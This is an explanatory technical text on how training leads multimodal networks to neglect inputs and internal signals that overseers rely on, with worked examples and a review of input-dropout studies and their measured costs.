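# Auxiliary objectives and input dropout for keeping ignored inputs and internal signals usable

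## How training makes a system stop carrying a signal

Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its weights in many small steps to lower a loss or raise a reward, called the *main objective*. This procedure, gradient descent, strengthens pathways that help the main objective and does little for the rest, so a trained system often fails to carry inputs and internal signals that people outside it want it to carry. Researchers have studied this effect mostly in networks that combine several modalities (types of input, such as images, sound and text), under names such as modality collapse, modality competition and unimodal bias. The effect makes oversight harder because the people who check a system may depend on a signal that the system does not need for the main objective.

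For example, a controller might have to hold the liquid in a tank at a set level using two gauges, a precise one with errors of about 0.1 units and a noisy one with errors of about 1 unit. The true level varies with a standard deviation of one unit. If the gauges' errors are independent, the best estimate weights each reading by the inverse of its error variance, so the precise gauge counts a hundred times as much as the noisy one. After training, the controller in effect uses only the precise gauge. This is a problem if the operator trusts the noisy gauge more, because it is a mechanical float that nobody can tamper with remotely, and checks the controller by watching how its internal estimate responds to the float. The estimate barely responds to the float, so when the precise gauge sticks, the controller follows the stuck reading even though the float contradicts it.

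Training worked correctly here, because neglecting the float is close to optimal for the reward alone. Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, argue that a network performs best when its dependence on each input is inversely proportional to that input's variance, and that balancing the inputs is therefore the wrong goal. Neglecting the float still harms the operator, whose needs are not part of the reward.

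### Stored, readable, used

A *channel* is any path that carries a distinct signal, such as a sensor, an input type, a latent code (a compressed internal summary), a direction in the activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output), or a written output. An *oversight channel* is one that people or a monitor read to check what the system perceives, computes or intends. The float is meant to be an oversight channel. Engineers read a signal out of a network by attaching a *head*, a small output module that predicts something from the network's hidden state. A *probe* is a head, usually linear, that they fit to the activations without changing the network.

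"The network ignores the float" can mean that the float's reading is not *stored*, not *readable*, or not *used*. The reading is stored if the activations contain the information in some form, readable if a simple decoder can extract it, and used if the system's behaviour depends on it. In practice, a controller could store the reading in a form that no linear probe recovers, or hold it in a readable form and never act on it.

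A fresh linear probe tests whether a signal is readable. The probe is a new linear decoder, fitted on labelled examples and scored on examples it has not seen. If it fails but a more powerful decoder succeeds, the signal is stored but not readable. If both fail, the signal is probably gone, though their failure doesn't prove it. A probe may also succeed because the information arrived by another route. *Progressive Fusion for Multimodal Integration* (2022) describes a design with separate encoders, the parts of the network that process image and sound before the two are combined. The design feeds the combined representation back into these encoders. The paper reports that linear classifiers fitted to each encoder's activations became more accurate after one round of feedback, which suggests that the image encoder's activations now held information from the sound.

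Testing whether a system uses a signal requires changing the signal, which a probe doesn't do. An input can be ablated by replacing it with its average or with a reading from an unrelated example, then measuring how much the output changes. An internal signal can be tested by setting the relevant direction in the activations to another value and checking whether behaviour changes accordingly. An operator can use a probe to find out whether the controller registers the float, but if the controller is to fall back on the float when the other gauge sticks, ablating the float needs to change the output.

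### Where the gradient goes

The simplest network that shows the problem has a separate two-layer pathway for each input and adds the results, so its prediction is $a_2a_1x_A + b_2b_1x_B$. Here $x_A$ is the precise gauge, $x_B$ is the float, and the $a$s and $b$s are weights that start small. Under a squared-error loss, each training step changes $b_1$ by an amount proportional to $b_2$ times the covariance between the current error and $x_B$.

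At the start, the error is nearly the whole target, so its covariance with $x_B$ is sizeable. Both pathways begin to grow, but the precise gauge's pathway grows faster and reaches a useful size first because that gauge has the higher covariance with the true level. The error then loses everything the precise gauge can predict, which is almost everything the float could have predicted. With both readings scaled to unit variance, the float's covariance with the error falls from 0.71 to 0.007. The factor $b_2$ has grown little by then, so the gradient for the float is now the product of two small numbers.

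The float is a nearly *redundant* signal because it is informative about the target, but another input already provides that information. A thermometer in the tank would be an *irrelevant* signal if temperature had no bearing on the level and did not help in interpreting either gauge. The main objective would never produce a consistent gradient towards carrying the temperature, even at the first training step and even if every other input were missing. The random initial weights may still let some temperature information through, but nothing in the main objective maintains it.

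The float gets a usable gradient as soon as the precise gauge is unavailable, but the thermometer gets one only if someone adds a training objective that depends on it. A method that works for one can therefore be useless for the other. Nearly all the theory and experiments below concern inputs that have some bearing on the target.

### How long one input is learned alone

In *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2023) worked out how long this one-sided phase lasts in deep linear networks. These networks stack layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them, so their output is a linear function of their inputs. Because the layers multiply one another, the loss still plateaus and drops suddenly during training, as it does in ordinary networks, but the equations remain solvable.

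Write $c_A$ and $c_B$ for the covariances of the two inputs with the target, and suppose that $|c_A|$ is the larger. Write $\tilde c_B$ for the covariance between $x_B$ and the error that remains once the network has fitted $x_A$. With $c_{AB}$ for the covariance between the inputs and $v_A$ for the variance of $x_A$,

$$\tilde c_B = c_B - \frac{c_A\,c_{AB}}{v_A}.$$

While all weights are small, each pathway grows exponentially at a rate set by its own covariance. Starting from weights of size $u_0$, pathway A becomes useful after a time $t_A \approx \tau\ln(1/u_0)/|c_A|$, where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. Pathway B has by then covered only the fraction $|c_B|/|c_A|$ of the same distance on a logarithmic scale, and must cover the rest at the lower rate $|\tilde c_B|$. The phase in which the network uses only one input therefore lasts

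$$t_B - t_A \approx \tau\,\frac{1-|c_B|/|c_A|}{|\tilde c_B|}\,\ln\frac{1}{u_0}, \qquad \frac{t_B}{t_A} \approx 1+\frac{|c_A|-|c_B|}{|\tilde c_B|}.$$

(For inputs with many components, the covariances become vectors and the bars become norms.) For the tank, the ratio is about 1 + (0.995 − 0.707)/0.0070, or 42. The controller therefore takes about 42 times as long to start using the float as it took to start using the precise gauge, and using the float reduces the remaining squared error by about one per cent. An engineer who stops training when the score levels off will stop long before the controller starts using the float.

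Correlation between the inputs can greatly lengthen the phase. If the target is $x_A + x_B$, with variances of 2 and 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, the ratio is $1 + 1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is 2 for independent inputs, about 6 at a correlation of 0.9, and about 51 at 0.99. At perfect correlation, $\tilde c_B$ is zero and the phase never ends. With other data, correlation can shorten the phase. If both inputs have unit variance and the target is $2x_A + x_B$, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the ratio from 2 to about 1.5, because correlation also brings $c_A$ and $c_B$ closer together. The second input stalls when $\tilde c_B$ is small and $c_A$ is clearly larger than $c_B$.

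The effect of depth depends on the layer where the pathways meet. If the inputs join in the first layer, the network learns from both at once and there is no one-sided phase. The later they join, the longer the phase, because each separate layer adds another small factor to the neglected pathway's gradient, while the weights after the meeting point have already grown large from learning the first input. Smaller initial weights lengthen the phase in absolute time. But in a network of $L$ layers whose inputs meet at an intermediate layer $L_f$ (beyond the second), $(t_B-t_A)/t_A$ scales as $u_0^{\,L-L_f}$, so smaller weights shorten the phase relative to $t_A$. Whether small initialisation makes the bias better or worse therefore depends on whether the phase is measured in absolute time or relative to $t_A$.

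The input that the network learns first may not be the more useful one. The network learns inputs in order of their covariance with the target, which rises with an input's scale. Suppose the target is $x_A + 3x_B$, where the inputs are independent and have variances of 4 and 1. Their covariances with the target are 4 and 3, so the network learns $x_A$ first, even though $x_A$ explains 4 units of the target's variance and $x_B$ explains 9. The network can therefore learn to use one sensor before a more informative one just because of the units of measurement. This is a reason to rescale inputs before training and to avoid treating early reliance on an input as evidence of its value.

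With plentiful data, the linear model eventually learns to use the second input unless that input is fully redundant. If the model has more parameters than the data can determine, it may fit the whole training set, including the noise, from the first input alone. No error is then left to train the weights on the second input. Zhang and colleagues call the result permanent unimodal bias. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports similar experimental results in deep nonlinear networks, where events early in training determine how well a network combines its inputs.

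The state of the encoders when joint training begins also affects the result. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) trained an audio and a visual classifier separately, saved each at various epochs, and started joint training from 25 combinations of the saved states. Different lengths of separate training gave the two inputs very different initial strengths. Synergy, the information available only from both inputs together, peaked at an intermediate amount of separate training.

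### A proof that inputs crowd each other out

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that the same thing happens in a network whose neurons, unlike those in linear networks, have thresholds. Their proof covers a stylised classification task with K classes and two inputs, each containing a distinct feature for each class. In most examples, either input is enough to identify the class, but the first input's feature is too weak in a small fraction $\mu_1$ of examples, and the second's is too weak in a fraction $\mu_2$. The network gives each input a one-layer encoder and adds the encoders' outputs. Its activation function is a smoothed ReLU that is zero for negative values, proportional to the $q$th power of the value just above zero (with $q$ at least 3), and linear after that.

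The proof tracks $\Gamma$, the alignment between an encoder's best neuron and the feature it should detect. Early in training, each step increases $\Gamma$ by an amount roughly proportional to $\Gamma^{q-1}$, so larger alignments grow faster and small initial differences widen rapidly. If $q = 3$, the signals are equally strong and one encoder's alignment starts ten per cent above the other's, the lower alignment has grown only about elevenfold from its tiny starting value by the time the higher one rises sharply. The encoder with the higher alignment then enters the linear range and the loss falls, leaving a gradient too weak for the other encoder to catch up before training has nearly converged. The encoders compete in this way separately for each class. An input with a stronger signal is more likely to be learned first, but Huang and colleagues show that even a much weaker input has a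 non-negligible chance of being learned first because of random initialisation.

The jointly trained network reaches zero training error, so its training error does not reveal the neglect. Its test error is approximately $p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that each input wins, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the test errors of networks trained on each input alone. This weighted average cannot be lower than the smaller of the two single-input errors. If the single-input networks fail on 2 and 4 per cent of examples and each input is equally likely to win, the joint network fails on about 3 per cent, even though it receives both inputs.

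Huang and colleagues describe the losing encoder as almost randomly guessing, which goes further than their theorem. The theorem shows that this encoder, tested by itself, has an error of at least 1/K, whereas random guessing among K classes gives an error of 1 − 1/K. An encoder that misses only one class entirely has an error of 1/K, which is consistent with encoders competing separately on each class. The paper's experiment on classifying items from images and text also found uneven losses across classes. When the image encoder from joint training was frozen and tested alone, its accuracy dropped to zero on some classes, including "fabric" and "business", though a network trained only on images had some success with them.

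### Identical inputs, unequal use

A network might still neglect one input because the inputs differ in quality. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* by feeding a network the same input twice. Their networks have one branch per input, and fusion modules at several layers let each branch draw on the other. To measure how much a branch relied on the other input, they replaced the features it received from that input with their training-set average and recorded the fraction of its accuracy it lost. In a hand-gesture network with colour and depth video, the colour branch lost 63 per cent of its accuracy without the depth features, while the depth branch lost 1 per cent without the colour features.

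They trained 80 networks on digits, 27 on objects and 60 on gestures, varying the learning rate and random initialisation. For each task, they compared giving the network two different inputs with giving it the same input twice. Many of the networks relied heavily on one input. With duplicated inputs, the imbalance was symmetric around a mean of about zero, so neither input was favoured overall. With different inputs, the mean shifted clearly towards the input that the network learned from faster.

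| Task | Inputs | Mean imbalance in use, different inputs | Best single-input accuracy | Joint accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | coloured image, grey image | 0.3 | 99.1% | 45.3% |
| 3D objects (ModelNet40) | front view, rear view | 0.1 | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| Hand gestures (NVGesture, no pre-training) | colour video, depth video | 0.4 | 77.6% | 79.8% |

The digit task is designed so that colour predicts the digit in training but mostly does not in testing. The joint network learned the colour shortcut and its accuracy fell to 45 per cent, although the grey image alone allows 99. Some of that loss comes from averaging the two branches' predictions, since the colour branch is of little use at test time. But when Wu and colleagues added training steps that sped up learning from whichever input was lagging, the joint accuracy rose to 91 per cent and the grey branch alone reached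 99, so the joint network was capable of learning the digits' shapes.

The other two rows are more worrying for oversight because joint training beat the best single input in both. An engineer looking at accuracy would not have noticed that the gesture network made almost no use of colour video in its depth branch. Wu and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty on the size of the weights increased the imbalance. Such penalties are routine, and they have the greatest effect on pathways that contribute little to the main objective.

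In *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026), three baseline models that look for anomalies in colour and depth images each also suppressed one input when trained on both. When trained on either input alone, they acquired information at similar rates, as measured by the trace of the Fisher information matrix (roughly, how sensitive a model's predictions are to its weights). *M3D-BFS* (2026), a system for analysing brain networks, first trains a separate encoder for each input to guard against what the literature calls modality laziness. Generative models have a related problem, in which a strong decoder ignores the latent code it receives.

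### Interference where the inputs meet

The explanations so far attribute neglect to timing, where the network learns one input first and little error remains to train the others. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a second cause in the fusion layers, which combine the encoders' outputs. A single neuron there may respond to features from several inputs. Suppose one neuron carries a useful feature of input A together with noise from input B. Training cannot suppress the noise without also weakening the useful feature. B's useful features arrive mixed with that noise and do little to lower the loss, so the network stops carrying them.

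Neurons are more often shared between inputs as the number of inputs grows. Chaudhuri and colleagues derive a lower bound on the fraction of neurons that mix inputs. For $m$ encoders of equal size, the bound simplifies to $1 - 1/m$, which rises from a half with two inputs to four fifths with five and then flattens out, although they describe it as growing quadratically with the number of inputs. They attribute the sharing to gradient updates that tend to have low rank, meaning that they move a layer's weights in only a few independent directions, too few to give each feature its own.

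They tested the account on MIMIC-IV, a large set of hospital records. To measure readability, they trained a linear classifier to predict the outcome from the activations of the encoder whose input the joint model ignored. The classifier did better on an identical encoder that also had to predict the outcome from its own input, and the gap widened as they added inputs. The damage therefore extends from the fusion layers back into the encoder. When they increased the weight on the ignored input more than fourfold, the rank of the combined representation dropped sharply, below that of an encoder trained on its own. They interpreted this as the model drawing on mostly noisy features in directions it already shared.

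If that reading is right, amplifying a neglected input late in training is a poor remedy. Changing the encoders so that noise and useful features got separate directions raised the AUC for predicting patient deaths from 0.824 to 0.853 when some inputs were missing at test time (the AUC is the probability that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance). The central theorems assume that every feature holds the same amount of unique information about the label, which is plainly untrue of a precise gauge and a noisy float. The interference account is therefore most useful for explaining how a network loses an input that its main objective could have used. Why the network never learns to use the float is better explained by the timing account.

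### Four ways to keep a signal

If a network neglects a signal because another input makes it redundant, hiding that other input at random during training restores the signal's gradient, because the signal is then the best remaining way to reduce error. An auxiliary loss, an extra training term for predicting the neglected signal, provides a gradient even when the signal is irrelevant to the main objective. Training the same network on a second task that depends on the signal also makes the signal useful, but the two tasks then share the network's capacity. A monitor head attached to the activations can read out whatever the network still carries, but it protects the signal only if the head's loss also updates the network.

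## Hiding inputs at random during training

*Input dropout* hides whole inputs from a network at random during training, so the network has to reduce its error using the rest. Researchers call it *sensor dropout* when they hide sensors and *modality dropout* when they hide input types. Text models have an equivalent, *word dropout*, which hides individual words. In the tank example, an engineer could restore the float's gradient by blanking the precise gauge in some training examples.

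The method adapts ordinary dropout, which switches off individual neurons at random to reduce overfitting. Ordinary dropout helps a neglected input much less, because some of the dominant input's neurons stay on at every step and usually carry enough information to keep the error low.

### The procedure

For a network with $M$ inputs, a training step works like this:

1. For each example, draw a mask, which is a list of $M$ ones and zeros. In the simplest version, each entry is one with probability $q$.
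2. If every entry is zero, draw again or switch one input back on.
3. Multiply each input, or the output of its encoder, by its entry in the mask. Some versions instead replace a missing input with a learned placeholder, a vector that training adjusts along with the weights.
4. Compute the loss for the main objective as usual and update the weights.

At test time, the network receives every input. The method needs no extra labels and doesn't slow the finished network. However, when every input is present, the network performs worse than one trained without dropout.

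*ModDrop* (2016), a gesture recognition method, was an early version of this technique for networks with several input types. It first trains the network on each input type separately, each with its own loss. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, left out this stage because it doesn't suit reinforcement learning well. A reinforcement learner generates its own training data by acting. A car that steers by laser encounters different situations from one that steers by camera, so parts of the network trained separately would learn from different data.

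Liu and colleagues' network drives a simulated racing car using three sensors: a set of ten physical measurements (such as speed and position on the track), a laser range finder and a front camera. Seven masks leave at least one sensor on, and the researchers start with each mask equally likely, so all three sensors are on in only one training example out of seven. This dropout is heavy compared with hiding each sensor independently 20 per cent of the time, which would leave all three on in about half the examples.

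They also rescale the remaining features to keep the total signal at a similar size. The camera supplies 87.9 per cent of the features, so when it is off, the network multiplies the other features by about eight.

In the paper's most prominent result, sensor noise reduced the driving score by 9.8 per cent for the policy trained with sensor dropout and by 51.7 per cent for a baseline. (A policy is the rule by which a controller turns observations into actions.) The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout, because the baseline was a set of three single-sensor policies with a controller choosing between them. The paper also reports a better test, in which sensors were blocked in otherwise similar networks. Policies trained with no dropout or with ordinary dropout did far worse without the camera, whereas the policy trained with sensor dropout could still drive with both the camera and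 the laser blocked. Judging by the final training scores, sensor dropout made performance with full inputs only slightly worse.

A policy that works under every mask may still steer differently under each one, which would jerk the car when a sensor fails. Liu and colleagues therefore added a penalty on disagreement, which pulls the action under each mask towards the action that currently scores best. With one of their two learning algorithms, sensor dropout alone reduced the variance in steering across masks from 0.118 to 0.082, and adding the penalty reduced it to 0.014. The penalty pushes the network towards representing what the sensors have in common. That suits a controller that must switch smoothly between sensors, but it is unlikely to help an operator who watches one sensor for information the others lack.

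### A calculation with two sensors

A small example shows how much weight a redundant input regains and what is lost in exchange. The numbers are illustrative and come from algebra, not an experiment. Suppose the target $s$ has variance 1, and a first reading $x_1$ is $s$ plus noise of variance 0.1. A second reading $x_2$ is $x_1$ plus further noise of variance 0.9, like a remote display that repeats the first gauge over a noisy line, so it is fully redundant given $x_1$. All variables have mean zero.

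A linear predictor estimates $s$ as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. During training, each input stays on with probability $q$, independently of the other, and otherwise becomes zero, with no rescaling. The expected squared error over all masks is

$$1 - 2q(w_1+w_2) + 1.1q\,w_1^2 + 2q\,w_2^2 + 2.2q^2\,w_1w_2.$$

The last term contains $q^2$ because it arises only when both inputs are on. It is the penalty for counting the same information twice, and dropout weakens it relative to the rest. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

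$$1.1\,w_1 + 1.1q\,w_2 = 1, \qquad 1.1q\,w_1 + 2\,w_2 = 1,$$

and therefore $w_2 = (1-q)/(2-1.1q^2)$. Discarding the examples in which both inputs are off would not change the answer, because their error doesn't depend on the weights.

| $q$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Error with both inputs | Error without $x_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0 | 0.091 | 1.000 |
| 0.95 | 0.862 | 0.050 | 0.093 | 0.906 |
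| 0.8 | 0.786 | 0.154 | 0.113 | 0.739 |
| 0.5 | 0.764 | 0.290 | 0.190 | 0.588 |

Without dropout, the predictor gives $x_2$ no weight. If $x_1$ is missing, the predictor's error is 1.0, the same as always guessing the average. With dropout, $x_2$ regains some weight and the error without $x_1$ falls, but it stays above 0.5, the lowest error possible from $x_2$ alone. Reaching 0.5 would require $w_2 = 0.5$, which would add too much noise when both inputs are present.

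In this example, light dropout reduces the error without $x_1$ much more than it raises the error with both inputs. For small dropout rates, $w_2$ and the improvement without $x_1$ both grow in proportion to the rate. The increase in error with both inputs grows with the square of the rate, because a small move away from the best weights hardly raises the error. Hiding inputs 5 per cent of the time lowers the error without $x_1$ by 0.094 and raises the error with both inputs by only 0.002. At $q = 0.5$, the error with both inputs rises by 0.099, of which 0.076 is noise from $x_2$. The rest comes from the sum of the two weights being too large.

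Hiding inputs 20 per cent of the time lowers average error only if $x_1$ is missing in more than about 8 per cent of cases. For 5 per cent dropout, the threshold is about 2 per cent. Many sensors fail less often than that, so the reason to use dropout may have to be the value of the second reading as a check.

Input dropout gives no weight to an irrelevant input. If a third input, $x_3$, has variance $v$ and is uncorrelated with $s$ and with both readings, its equation is $v\,w_3 = 0$, so its weight is zero for every $q$. Even when $x_3$ is the only input left, the best prediction is the average. Input dropout therefore never makes the controller use the thermometer.

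### Telling the network which inputs are missing

In this example, the predictor has to use the same $w_2$ whether or not $x_1$ is present. If the engineer supplies the mask as an extra input, a network can learn separate weights for each case. It would set $w_1 = 0.909$ and $w_2 = 0$ when both readings are present, and $w_2 = 0.5$ when $x_1$ is missing. The errors are then 0.091 and 0.5, the lowest possible in each case, so hiding inputs during training no longer increases the error when both readings are present.

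This is ideal if the system only has to survive failures it can detect. It doesn't help an operator who uses $x_2$ to check $x_1$, because the network again ignores $x_2$ whenever $x_1$ is present. In this example, the operator wants an estimate that responds to both readings, but responding to both is what makes the estimate less accurate when both are present.

The difference matters when a sensor fails without anyone noticing. Suppose $x_1$ sticks at a value unrelated to $s$, drawn from its usual range, while $x_2$ keeps working. A predictor trained without dropout has an expected squared error of 1.91. A predictor trained with dropout that also receives the mask has the same error, because the mask still marks $x_1$ as present. Dropout without the mask reduces the error to 1.42 at $q = 0.8$ and to 1.23 at $q = 0.5$, but both are still worse than ignoring the sensors and guessing the average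 of $s$.

Dropout trains a network to handle missing readings, but a stuck gauge gives a wrong one. An engineer worried about silent faults could train on them directly by replacing $x_1$ with a reading from an unrelated example. Doing this in 20 per cent of examples, with $x_2$ always on, gives $w_1 = 0.505$ and $w_2 = 0.278$. The error under a silent fault falls to 0.88, and the error with both sensors working is 0.178. Both errors are lower than when half the inputs are blanked.

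Even without receiving the mask, a large network could learn a special response to missing inputs, because a nonlinear network can easily recognise a long run of exact zeros or a learned placeholder. *MSNN-LINet* (Clinger, 2026) uses zeros instead of placeholders for this reason, in a network that classifies scenes from colour and depth images. Each input has its own stream of layers, and a third stream adds up their outputs at every layer. A blanked stream adds exactly nothing to that sum, which is meant to make the third stream learn from the signals present instead of learning a response to absence.

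A network may not use the mask as fully as the algebra allows. Liu and colleagues gave their driving policy the mask, yet sensor dropout still changed how the policy used its sensors when all of them were on. They compared the sensitivity of the car's actions to the physical and laser readings with their sensitivity to the camera. With dropout, the ratio fell from 1.65 to 1.28 under one learning algorithm and from 1.46 to 1.17 under the other, where 1 means equal sensitivity. An engineer can find out how much dropout changes a given network's use of its inputs only by ablating the protected input while all the others are present.

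### Measured costs

How much dropout harms a trained network depends on the dropout rate, the amount of data and how the network combines its inputs. In *AffectVerse*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested three rates in a model that recognises emotions from video, sound and text. They applied dropout to an added module that learns to predict how the video and sound will continue.

| Dropout rate | Full-input cost (points) | Gap between full and missing input (points) |
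| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 5.12 |
| 0.15 | 0.57 | about 1.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.95 | 0.66 |

The gap is the difference between the full-input score and the score with an input missing, so it can shrink because the full-input score falls, without any gain in robustness. If all these figures are points on the same average score, the score with an input missing rose by about 2.7 points at a rate of 0.15 and by about 2.5 points at 0.30. In that case, raising the rate from 0.15 to 0.30 did not improve robustness, and the gap shrank because performance with all inputs present got worse. Studies of input dropout would be easier to interpret if they reported both scores instead of the gap.

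Zafar, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2026), in *When More Modalities Hurt*, found that hiding inputs during training did not worsen performance when all inputs were present. They trained small networks to identify which of five engine components had failed in 885 truck repair cases. The inputs were technicians' written complaints, fault codes from the trucks' computers, and sensor data. They hid each input with a probability of 0.2 and restored the complaints if all three were hidden.

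Accuracy with all the chosen inputs present rose from 67.9 to 68.8 per cent for complaints and codes together, and from 67.2 to 67.9 per cent for all three inputs. Dropout may have reduced overfitting, which is a serious problem with so few cases. But the gains are smaller than the variation between test folds. Even the larger improvement over using complaints alone, which gave 65.3 per cent accuracy, is not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

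Dropout can do little for an input that carries little information, such as the sensor data. A network using only the sensors scored 47.0 per cent, while always naming the most common component would score 41.5 per cent. Even with dropout, the network did better without the sensors than with them. The paper also reports that accuracy on fuel-system faults rose from 15 per cent with complaints alone to 38 per cent with complaints, codes and dropout. That comparison adds codes and dropout at the same time, and with only 60 such cases, the difference is about 14 trucks.

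The harm from losing an input also depends on how a model combines its inputs. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared 27 combinations of model and dataset, in which each model classified examples made up of text and an image. In 26 of the 27, the model trained on both inputs scored highest when given both, but without the image it scored lower than a model trained only on text. Removing the image lowered F1 (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) by 4.74 points on average, with drops ranging from 0.08 to 20.29. The drop was generally larger in models that mix the inputs heavily through cross-attention, in which each input's features select and combine features from the other.

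One of their comparisons is close to random dropout, though they didn't test dropout itself. They trained models from scratch with one loss on the full input and another on the same task without the image, and compared this with a repair made after training. The repair edits a single layer, rotating the main directions in which it reads its input towards those of a matching text-only model. The table gives the changes in F1 on the task of judging whether an image supports a sentence.

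| Model | Method | Without the image | With both inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-attention | training on both cases | +13.57 | −0.94 |
| Cross-attention | editing one layer | +8.06 | −0.11 |
| CLIP, averaged features | training on both cases | +2.16 | −1.40 |
| CLIP, averaged features | editing one layer | +1.43 | −0.97 |
| BLIP-2 | training on both cases | +4.41 | −0.53 |
| BLIP-2 | editing one layer | +0.01 | +0.01 |

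Training on both cases recovered more than the edit did in every model, but lowered scores on full inputs by between half a point and a point and a half. In the cross-attention model, it recovered two thirds of the 20 points that the original model lost without the image. The edit was almost useless in BLIP-2, which Sui and colleagues attribute to dependencies between the inputs being spread over many layers. An engineer who can't retrain a model could try the edit, but it probably won't replace dropout.

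### Choosing which input to hide

To protect a signal, an engineer has to hide whatever makes it redundant. In the two-sensor example, $x_2$ regains weight only because training sometimes hides $x_1$. Hiding only $x_2$ leaves its weight, $w_2$, at zero whatever the rate. Hiding only $x_1$, in 20 per cent of examples, raises $w_2$ to 0.179, slightly more than when both inputs are subject to dropout at that rate. The error is then 0.120 with both inputs and 0.707 without $x_1$.

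In a large network, it may be unclear which input that is. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) use the network's attention weights to identify it in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*. Their two-armed robot runs a *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model also receives the currents in the robot's motors, which show when the arms touch something.

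At each training step, one method adds up how much attention the part of the network that generates actions gives to each input. In the next step, it hides the input with the largest share in a random subset of examples. It also adds a small term to the loss that rewards an even spread of attention.

The researchers tested the robot five times on each of six tasks, such as closing a zipper and folding a towel. To simulate a failing camera link, they blanked all camera images 10 per cent of the times the robot planned its next movements.

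| Training | Successes with vision intact | Successes with intermittent vision loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No dropout | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | not tested |

The fall from 14 successes to 2 is too large to be due to chance, and it shows how badly a policy can fail when it loses an input only occasionally. The result for targeted dropout is encouraging but less precise than it looks. The robot unplugged a plug in three of five attempts with its cameras working and in all five with them failing. That difference must be partly chance, and it offset losses on other tasks. With the cameras working, targeted dropout also failed to close the zipper in all five attempts, while the ordinary policy had succeeded three times. Shikada and colleagues suggest that relying less on vision may have made precise grasping harder. If so, the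 equal totals hide worse performance on the tasks that need vision most, even when all inputs are available.

The comparison with random dropout doesn't show that choosing the right input to hide balanced the attention, because the random version also lacked the term that rewards even attention. That term seems to explain much of the balance. Before dropout began, it had already brought the shares of attention to 0.29 for language, 0.37 for vision and 0.34 for the motor currents. Dropout lowered vision's share to 0.19, but it returned to 0.37 once dropout ended. In the random version, vision's final share was 0.95.

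Attention is also an imperfect measure of use, because the network may attend to an input but make little use of it. In this model, some layers mix language and image features before the attention that Shikada and colleagues measure, so the attention shares don't cleanly separate the two. A loss term that evens out attention might improve the measured shares more than the robot's behaviour. The robot's successes under vision loss are better evidence that it had learned to manage without constant images, although they don't show which component was responsible.

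In *AMB-DSGDN*, Wang, Shou and colleagues (2026) use a milder form of targeting to recognise emotions in conversation. They estimate how much each input contributes, discard a random portion of the dominant input's features, and scale up the rest. Like ordinary dropout, this leaves some of the dominant input available, so it trains the network less strongly to work without that input.

### Choosing when to hide it

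A network's reliance on particular inputs is set early in training, so the timing of dropout matters. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition*, trained a model to recognise emotions from sound and video, and found that longer training did not correct its early neglect of video. Accuracy from video alone was 35.1 per cent after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and 35.4 per cent after 100. When they slowed learning from sound early in training, it reached 49.7 per cent within 50 epochs.

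Starting with heavy dropout is also risky, because a network that rarely receives its inputs together has little chance to learn how to combine them. Clinger compared several schedules on a set of indoor scenes with 19 categories. The static schedule blanked a stream with a probability of 0.48 from the start. The delayed schedule used no dropout for 20 epochs and then increased it over the next 15. The progressive schedule began at about 2 per cent and rose steadily to its maximum over 30 epochs. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the categories.

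| Schedule | Maximum rate | Both inputs | Colour only | Depth only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No dropout | none | 43.5 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Static | 0.48 | 43.2 | 32.9 | 33.7 |
| Delayed | 0.48 | 43.8 | 33.7 | 36.5 |
| Progressive | 0.48 | 45.2 | 33.7 | 35.7 |
| Progressive | 0.8 | 44.1 | 35.1 | 37.3 |

Without dropout, this network had a different problem from the tank controller. It used both inputs but could do very little with either alone. Removing one stream lowered its accuracy on the training data by 75 to 80 points. With dropout of any kind, the drop was no more than about 15 points, and each stream alone came close to the accuracy of a separate network trained only on that input (36.0 per cent for colour and 37.4 for depth). A large drop after removing an input therefore shows that the network uses that input, but not that it could work from that input alone.

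The schedule mattered much less than whether there was any dropout. Clinger writes that every schedule improved on no dropout when both inputs were present, but in the paper's own results the static schedule scored slightly lower than no dropout. The progressive schedule did best, with a gain of 1.7 points. Clinger attributes this to the lack of abrupt changes, and notes that the weights were visibly disturbed when dropout began under the delayed schedule. Clinger reports no measure of variation between runs, so the ranking of the schedules is tentative. On a second, smaller set of scenes, the progressive schedule again greatly improved the single-input scores, but the score with both inputs rose only from 50.1 to 50.8 per cent.

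A *curriculum* changes the difficulty of training in a planned order, and it can weaken an input without removing it. *FACTR* (2025), a method for robot tasks that involve contact, blurs the camera images so that the policy learns to attend to its force readings. The blur is strongest at the start of training and then fades. Clinger uses the reverse schedule so that the network learns to combine its inputs before it has to do without one, whereas FACTR prevents vision from becoming dominant. Shikada and colleagues point out that FACTR doesn't measure which input would dominate, so engineers have to know this beforehand.

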